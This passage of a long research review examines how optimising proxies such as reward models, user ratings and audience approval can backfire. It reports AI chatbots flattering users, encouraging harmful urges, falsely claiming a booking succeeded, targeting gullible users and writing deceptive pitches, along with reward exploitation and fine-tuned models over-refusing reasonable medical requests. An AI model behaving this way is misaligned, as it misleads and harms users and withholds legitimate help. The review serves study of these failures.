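This rule can be too strict. When the goal also followed a power law but had a thinner tail than the error, their calculation showed harm only once selection reached about one in four million.

Overall accuracy can hide a serious problem of this kind. In the earlier example with an error of standard deviation 1, suppose that one answer in a thousand contains something that makes the reward model add 20 points to its score, however good or bad the answer is. The correlation between proxy and quality falls only from 0.71 to 0.65, but the results of a large search change completely.

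| Number of answers | Expected quality without the overrated feature | Expected quality with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

These figures are also a new calculation. A set of ten answers rarely includes one with the overrated feature, but a set of a thousand usually does, and the search then picks an answer that has it. The slight recovery at 10,000 occurs because about ten answers now have the feature, and the better ones among them still tend to score higher. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove more generally that a defect confined to a fraction *δ* of the highest scores has little effect until *n* approaches 1/*δ*.

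Penalties for moving away from the starting model are meant to keep a model where the reward model is still accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward by slightly increasing how often it gives extremely overrated answers. Its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changes, and its answers may be no better on average.

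Kwa and his co-authors also looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, and when the researchers searched for text constructed to score highly, they found no enormous rewards. One test on random text gave an ambiguous result. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the researchers think real errors probably depend on the quality of the answer, and their reassuring theorems assume that they don't.

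### Errors that depend on the goal

Even normally distributed errors can reverse the gains if they are larger for bad answers, as they were for the losing actions in Arbital's example. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors vary most where quality is lowest, best-of-*n* selection can end up worse than picking an answer at random. In one of their simulations, a proxy ordered about 83% of pairs correctly, but its results still got worse as the search grew.

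El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an extreme example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and the tail is thickest where the goal is lowest. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

Questions with right and wrong answers show the mechanism most clearly. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both sets of scores are normal, the averages matter most in a small search and the spreads matter most in a large one. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. The incorrect side catches up at about

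*n*\* = exp[(*μ*c − *μ*w)² / 2(*σ*w − *σ*c)²],

where *μ* is the mean score, *σ* is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong.

The turning point is very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, the formula gives an *n*\* of about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Two reward models with the same average advantage for correct answers could therefore allow very different amounts of search before the turning point.

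### How often does the fall occur?

Yano and his co-authors used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall. Accuracy improved slowly or levelled off in some cases and declined in others.

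Gui and colleagues found the fall to be rare. They examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, and all the failures were in programming. They also tested four reward models on up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, no curve showed a statistically reliable fall.

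One of the four reward models failed when it was given only the answer. Its accuracy on the harder set of problems peaked at the best of 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at the best of 256. The unfamiliar format seems to have caused the failure, rather than the missing question, because accuracy did not fall significantly when the researchers kept the usual format and masked the question. This broadly fits Gao and colleagues' explanation.

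The two studies are compatible, because Yano's team searched through far more answers and some declines may begin only after 32 or 256 answers. As Gui and colleagues note, a rising curve is not evidence of what happens in searches larger than the one tested.

Reinforcement learning can apply more optimisation pressure, and the gold score still sometimes falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on training with rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. On a separate set of difficult medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 percentage points from its peak. Because the test questions differed from those in training, the result combines the effect of optimising a proxy with the difficulty of transferring to new material.

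### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied early stopping in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for a target. They varied the world, the true reward and the proxy. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy.

They explain this geometrically, treating every possible way of behaving as a point in a many-sided solid and each reward as a direction in which behaviour improves according to that reward. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. Eventually the path reaches the surface of the solid, which exists because behaviour has limits. For example, an agent can't spend more than all of its time in one place. The path then follows the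 surface in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

This picture leads to a stopping rule if developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most *θ*. They track how fast the proxy improves for a given change in behaviour, as a share of its fastest possible rate, and stop training when this share falls below sin *θ*. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall. With a bound of 10 degrees, training can continue until progress drops to 17% of the maximum rate, whereas a bound of 60 degrees requires stopping at 87%.

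In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Because the rule protects against the worst of the rewards that could be the true one, it stops training while most of them would still be rising.

The guarantee depends on the bound being correct. If the real angle is larger than the bound, the agent may do as badly as it would have with no rule. The angle compares the two rewards across all states and actions, including those the agent seldom reaches, so checking the bound requires knowing about errors in situations that may not have come up yet. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. Applying the rule also requires an estimate of how often the agent takes each action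 in each state, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

Simpler rules, with other assumptions, exist for best-of-*n* selection. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores of the answers generated so far, treat the curve with the higher average as the correct answers, and stop once the search passes the estimated *n*\*. This method needs no labels, and it improved accuracy and saved computation on datasets where the fall occurred. It did not improve accuracy on other datasets, and it can fail if incorrect answers have the higher average score. Gui and colleagues use answers whose correctness they know to choose a limit on *n*, then test that limit on other answers. Their method requires fewer assumptions about the error, but it needs a way to measure the goal.

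### Which claim of irrelevance fits?

The claim that every proxy fails is most plausible when scores are enormously wrong for a few answers, or vary more for bad answers than for good ones, and the search is large enough to exploit this. It is also more plausible when developers keep one reward model fixed while the language model moves further from the answers that people compared. They can instead collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model along the way. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same distance *d* in *k* stages, with a new reward model for each, would add *βd* log *k* to the final gold score. The estimate assumes that *α* and *β* stay constant across stages, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

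The claim that most sensible proxies track the goal is more plausible when their errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and the search is moderate. The results on mathematics with up to 256 answers fit these conditions fairly well. But proxies that track the goal aren't necessarily interchangeable. In the bell-curve example, the proxy with the smaller error yields more than twice as much quality as the other at every search size. The choice between proxies would be unimportant only if their errors were about equally large.

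In mathematics and programming, developers can often find by testing the point at which further optimisation makes results worse, at least for the amount of search they plan to use. This weakens Maier and colleagues' case for limiting optimisation itself in those fields. Testing is harder in open-ended conversation, where the only available check may be more human approval. The gold-model experiments also leave out any gap between what people approve of and what is good for them. That gap contributed to the excessively agreeable model that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, and a larger reward model trained on the same judgements would not close it.

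## Chatbots trained for user approval, engagement and compliance

People sometimes approve of answers that do them no good because the answers flatter them. A user who hears that a bad plan is brilliant may rate the answer highly, come back for more advice and carry out the plan. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a chatbot agrees with users or flatters them more than the facts justify.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

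OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, and their weights affect how the model behaves. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, trained with an additional signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

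OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. As with X's formula, changing the relative weights of the signals can change which of two answers scores higher, so a flattering answer may come to outscore a candid one.

Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. User approval was therefore both a training reward and a reason to release the model. Because the A/B test measured approval, it couldn't show whether users approved of the wrong things.

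The problem became clear within two days of the full release. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A few days later, it said it would test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence against the launch was testers' impressions.

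The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the incident is not a clean comparison of two objectives. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. But the same people used ChatGPT before, during and after the update, so its users alone can't explain the change in behaviour.

### Learning which users to mislead

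Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tried training a chatbot on nothing but user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In each round the chatbot talked to these users, and training then made its best-rated answers more likely and its worst-rated ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

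- **Therapy.** Users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The chatbot's booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
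- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Real users would often rate such answers badly, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users now rewarded sound advice, while a minority, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else sound advice. When the researchers changed only the user's character traits in a nearly identical conversation, the advice changed too.

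In the part of the study closest to a swap experiment, two groups rewarded different answers during the same training run, and the model learned to give each group the kind of answer that group had rewarded. The ratings therefore made a large difference to its behaviour.

Harm to so few people is hard to see in an average. If the chatbot misleads only 2% of users, at least 98% of conversations look normal, and this version scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o incident, so 2% would be 10 million people. The 2% is an assumption of the experiment, not an estimate of how many real users would reward harmful answers.

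Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round, up to 75% of the data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the safety tests. They also used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped claiming false success and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often failed to flag as harmful. The filter had in effect changed the objective from winning approval to winning it without obvious harm, and the chatbot's behaviour changed accordingly.

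The study used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad answers, so it shows that training on ratings can produce such answers but not how often it does. They expect ratings from paid annotators to be harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. They did not train a second chatbot on annotators' ratings to test this.

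### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Companies and campaigns may also train models to win over an audience. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas, who compared two versions of each message and explained their choices. The researchers then trained the models to write more like the winning versions and to predict the audience's comments.

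The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, along with the share of messages that misrepresented the product or contained disinformation. GPT-4o judged the messages.

| Rewarded for | Model | Contests won (%) | Deceptive before (%) | Deceptive after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Votes | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
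| Votes | Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Engagement | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Engagement | Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular. The paper's headline percentages make most of the increases look larger than they are. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but that rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures come from different training runs, and in the run with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

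El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric again became more common. Election disinformation did not change on average, whereas it had risen by an average of 25% with the original audience. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 6%, after rising by 22% with the original audience. Only the audience changed, so this is a modest comparison of objectives. It suggests that the side effects depend on whose approval a model is trained to win.

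The differences may partly be noise. Neither audience influenced the untrained Qwen model, yet 1.7% of its posts contained disinformation in one set of runs and 2.7% in the other. The study also lacks a control group of models trained on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much of the deception came from pursuing the audience's approval and how much from any further training on the models' own writing.

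The gains in approval carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, human judges preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 56% of the time, close to its success rate with the simulated customers. But real buyers can also discover that a claim is false, such as that a phone case is made of silicone, and El and Zou acknowledge that feedback from people who know the facts might discourage models from making up claims.

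### Obeying a request that makes no sense

Compliance is a natural proxy for helpfulness, since a chatbot that does what people ask is usually more useful. The proxy fails when a request rests on a mistake. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models for misinformation about 50 drugs. For example, they asked the models to explain why one drug was safer than another when the two names were the generic and brand names of the same medicine. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

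GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B followed 47, and Llama 3 70B, the most resistant, rejected 21. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would respond.

Changing the prompt helped a lot. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When they also reminded the models of the need to recall facts about the drugs first, each rejected 47 and gave the right reason. GPT-4o-mini rejected 31 and Llama 3 70B rejected 46. Llama 3 8B also refused much more often, but mostly without explaining what was wrong with the request.

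A model that refuses because the prompt allows it to is still following instructions. So two graders who both measure compliance could reward opposite answers if one checks only whether the model wrote what the user requested and the other also checks whether it followed a standing instruction to reject false premises.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals, and tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and Llama 3 8B's from 30 to 99. The refusals also extended to requests about singers, writers and places with two names. Scores on ten tests of general and medical knowledge hardly changed.

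The fine-tuned models also complied with fewer reasonable requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 out of 20 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests would be a serious fault in a medical assistant, although 20 requests are too few for a precise estimate.

The fine-tuning experiment compares the same models before and after training towards a different target, and some of what it measured, such as the response to sensible requests, was not part of that target. The original failure is weaker evidence about objectives because the researchers, who attribute it to training for helpfulness, did not test versions of the models without that training.

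### Flattering advice and its effects

Users may be the worst judges of flattery when the advice concerns their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven widely used models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the poster was wrong, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

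The team then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, those with the endorsing chatbot were afterwards about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Two further experiments, in which another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel, had similar results. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those whose actions had been endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

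In the imagined quarrels, readers had already judged the participant's side wrong, so greater confidence was a mistake. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have been right. The experiments also compared chatbots that endorsed the participant with ones that disapproved, so criticism could account for part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement.

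Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with this by removing affirming language from a neutral chatbot's answers. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. Many topics involved questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

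People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after each conversation and found it more helpful than people who used the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent as much time with other people. The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well participants felt other people understood them, and their emotional well-being did not differ from that of the other groups. There is therefore some evidence of harm, but it is narrow, and the lower social satisfaction was an exploratory result.

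In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer who selected chatbots based on these choices would favour sycophancy even though users did not think it improved the advice.

Both teams set their chatbots' style with instructions instead of training them on different rewards. Their results show how sycophancy affects people and that training on people's ratings would reward it, but not how much sycophancy a particular training objective produces.

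### Appeal and attachment over a month

Developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, but people may use a chatbot for months. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured how opinions change with use. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a style that includes humour, simulated emotion and talk about the model itself. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the model every weekday for four weeks.

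The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the colder, more formal ones. The first five rows are in points on a 0 to 100 scale, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
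| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 (not significant) |

These measures would lead a developer to choose different products. Engagement in the first conversation clearly favours the relationship-seeking style, but helpfulness gives no reason to prefer it. By the twentieth conversation, that style had lost more than half of its advantage, partly because people came to like the formal versions more. Measuring how often people return could be worse than asking for their opinions, since the relationship-seeking versions increased attachment and the desire for more AI companionship even as they became less appealing.

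Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a formal one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They also found that appeal and attachment were both highest for a moderately relationship-seeking model and lower for the most extreme version, so making a chatbot as relationship-seeking as possible is not the best way to please users.

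Evidence from everyday use is consistent with this but harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots over time and found that sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. More intensive use at the start was also associated with nearly double the odds of still using a chatbot at the follow-up. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so people whose friendships were already fading may have turned to one for company. The study also did not compare chatbots built for engagement with other chatbots.

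### The case for approval and compliance

Developers still have reason to consider what users think. OpenAI still finds thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback was also among the signals it was monitoring when it recognised the problem with the GPT-4o update. As Williams and colleagues point out, such ratings cost developers nothing, arrive continuously and can help a model adapt to people with different needs. For instance, paid judges may miss that an explanation confuses beginners, which the beginners would notice at once.

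Users can also approve of a chatbot that benefits them. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a six-week trial of chatbots that coached people to be more active. An empathetic version tended to raise participants' step counts and their opinion of its usefulness. The evidence is weak, because 18 participants dropped out and the empathetic style did not consistently improve ratings. But warmth need not involve telling people they are right, since a coach can be kind to someone who has missed a week of exercise and still ask them to go for a walk.

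Rewarding compliance has a similar defence, since most requests are reasonable and a developer who rewarded only refusals would get a model that refuses everything. The drug experiment suggests rewarding refusal when a request's premise is false and compliance when it is sound. Its training examples contained only illogical requests, which may be why the models also refused some sensible ones.

It is less clear which kind of approval to measure. In Kirk's trial, the relationship-seeking style lost its advantage when people were asked whether an answer was helpful instead of whether it was engaging. Sycophancy would have kept its advantage in Ibrahim's trial, because people also found the flattering chatbot more helpful. Later ratings might work better, as OpenAI assumed when it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But someone who never learns that the advice was bad may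 be just as satisfied a month later.

Researchers could test directly whether the choice of objective matters by training two copies of a chatbot, one on ratings collected straight after each conversation and the other on ratings from the same users some weeks later. They could then randomly assign new users to one copy or the other and compare the two groups on an outcome that neither rating measures, such as whether people who asked for advice about a quarrel had made peace.

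## Random and wrong rewards that still improved performance

When a mathematics problem has one right answer, a short program can replace human judges and reward models. It compares the final answer in the model's solution with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Most open models that reason step by step have been trained this way, which researchers call *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Answer keys contain mistakes and models can exploit flaws in the checking programs, but this reward is much closer to the goal than a user's thumbs-up. Yet in 2025 one widely used model improved almost as much when researchers assigned the rewards at random, which is the strongest experimental evidence that an objective function can be irrelevant.

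### From checked answers to training

Most of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 16. GRPO scores each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training then makes the text of answers with positive scores more likely and the text of those with negative scores less likely.

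With random rewards, a correct answer is as likely to get a negative score as a positive one, so the effects on the model should cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, gives a formula for how much signal survives random errors: 1 minus the share of wrong answers that earn a reward, minus the share of correct answers that don't. If a coin flip decides the reward, both shares are one half, so the signal is zero.

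### Five rewards for one model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, on the same questions with five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often before training | 27.1 |
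| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

This is close to a swap experiment, except that the test measures exactly what the first reward reinforces, which should favour correct rewards. Even so, the coin flip achieved almost three-quarters of their gain. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random eventually led to similar gains, and the model stayed unchanged only when no answer was rewarded.

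Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the OLMo models improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. Even the Qwen model gained much less on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition held after the model's training data ended. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

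The improvement came partly from the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before this training, it did so in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for those in ordinary language. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Across the different rewards, more than half of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

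Shao and colleagues then made the model begin each solution with a sentence about using Python, which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from the box reward disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers under the same restriction still improved the score on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

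### Does clipping cause the gains?

Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards strengthen a habit because of *clipping*, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of each fragment of text. The limit is usually 20% of the old probability, so a fragment with a probability of 85% can rise to 100%, but one with a probability of 5% can only reach 6%. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model already tended to write. When they removed clipping, in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some further runs without clipping did improve, apparently by chance.

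Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of text fragments, and the model often improved without it and sometimes got worse with it. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps without clipping, before training became unstable and its score collapsed. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) also reports significant gains without clipping, but its rewards were not random, since they depended on the format and length of an answer.

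Chen's team also calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This is weaker evidence against clipping as the cause than it seems, because under random rewards the ordinary part points in a different direction each time and averages out to about zero. A much smaller push in a constant direction could still add up over hundreds of steps. The runs without clipping are more convincing. They show that clipping is not necessary for a gain, though it may still contribute to one.

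### Had the model seen the test?

Models learn from web pages, some of which contain test problems with their solutions. Researchers call this *contamination*. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and letting them continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problem exactly.

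Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, to make a test that no model could have seen. They trained the Qwen model on 700 expressions of each length and tested it on 300 others. When the reward depended on how close the answer was to the correct one, performance rose steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Reversed rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

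On the clean problems, the choice of reward mattered a great deal. But those problems differ from MATH-500 in more than contamination. They are long sums with many decimal places, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for them, or the reverse. The model was also less likely to get the sums right to begin with.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorised answers inside the Qwen model. As Qwen trained on rewards for wrong answers, it assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 problems and lower probability to the text of the problems. Llama and OLMo models assigned lower probability to both. The researchers traced the change to a few middle layers of Qwen, and they could raise or lower its score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular units in those layers. This is good evidence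 that Qwen was recalling answers.

Random rewards also produced a small gain on LiveMathBench, where the model had nothing to recall. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues think it had learned to set out its solutions better.

### The strength of the starting model

Chen's team thinks the effect of random rewards depends on how often the model is right before training. If *c* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, random rewards destroy, on average, *c*(*G* − *c*)/*G* units of the signal that would have favoured the correct answers. For a group of 16, that is 4 units when 8 answers are correct but only 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less of this signal.

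The formula doesn't explain why a strong model should gain anything. The signal destroyed exactly equals what correct rewards would have supplied, so the average signal left is zero however strong the model is. A model with only 2 correct answers out of 16 also loses just 1.75 units, yet nobody expects it to benefit.

The experiments fit the idea better than the formula does. The distilled Llama model improved under random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, despite possible contamination. When Chen and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on harder competition problems, its score fluctuated without improving much. Contamination is therefore not enough to produce a gain. The distilled Llama model's base and teacher models both show signs of exposure to MATH-500, so the experiments don't show that gains occur without contamination.

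### Random rewards at different stages of training

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by using newly generated arithmetic questions and copies of one OLMo model saved at different points in its development. They trained each copy separately with correct rewards and with random rewards.

- A copy from early in pretraining hardly improved with either reward. The average gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
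- A copy from the end of pretraining started at 2.5%. Correct rewards raised its score by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by 4.3.
- A copy from just after the developers had switched to more selective and task-focused data started at 13.5%. Random rewards now raised its score by 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and these account for the gain.

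The last result was not stable. Across twelve copies from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. Identifying the best runs requires an answer key, and using one to choose among them brings back the information that the random rewards left out.

Mao's team also trained two of the copies on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. So the accuracy of the answers in training, which Chen's team emphasises, can't explain the whole difference.

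In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with meaningless text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. One copy of the model still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. When the whole prompt was meaningless, no run got above 23%. Training seems to have strengthened a general approach to maths problems that the model already had. Mao and colleagues accept that the improvement may be superficial. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already produce.

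Whether random rewards help may also depend on how varied the training questions are. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found that random rewards can help within a narrow field such as mathematics if the model already tends to answer correctly. On a broad mixture of requests, random rewards made the model's output more random and damaged its abilities. The narrow set had 100 prompts and the broad one 10,000, so the number of prompts may account for some of the difference.

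### The debate in late 2026

In October 2026 Gupta and Joshi still regarded the mechanism as an open question, because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in 2025, but they present clipping as the explanation in the 2026 version of their paper. In that version they also say that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

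The explanations are partly compatible. Contamination very likely explains much of the Qwen model's gain on MATH-500, but it can't explain OLMo's gains on newly generated problems. Clipping favours outputs the model is already likely to produce, which could be memorised answers or code. Wu's team thinks clipping raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by leading it to retrieve memorised answers, not by reinforcing its habit of writing code. In the successful cases, the model could already do much better than its test score suggested, and noisy training sometimes pushed it towards its better habits.

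### Good behaviour from wrong rewards in recorded data

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect in simulated robots and other control tasks two years before the experiments on Qwen. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the system learns from a fixed record of earlier actions, with a reward attached to each step, and can't try things out itself.

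One task was to make a simulated hopping robot move forward as fast as possible without falling. The researchers replaced the true rewards in the recorded data with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. Training on these altered rewards often produced behaviour much better than the recorded behaviour, and better than behaviour learned by imitating it. In some cases, the results also beat those from training on the true rewards. The effect appeared with several algorithms and on dozens of datasets.

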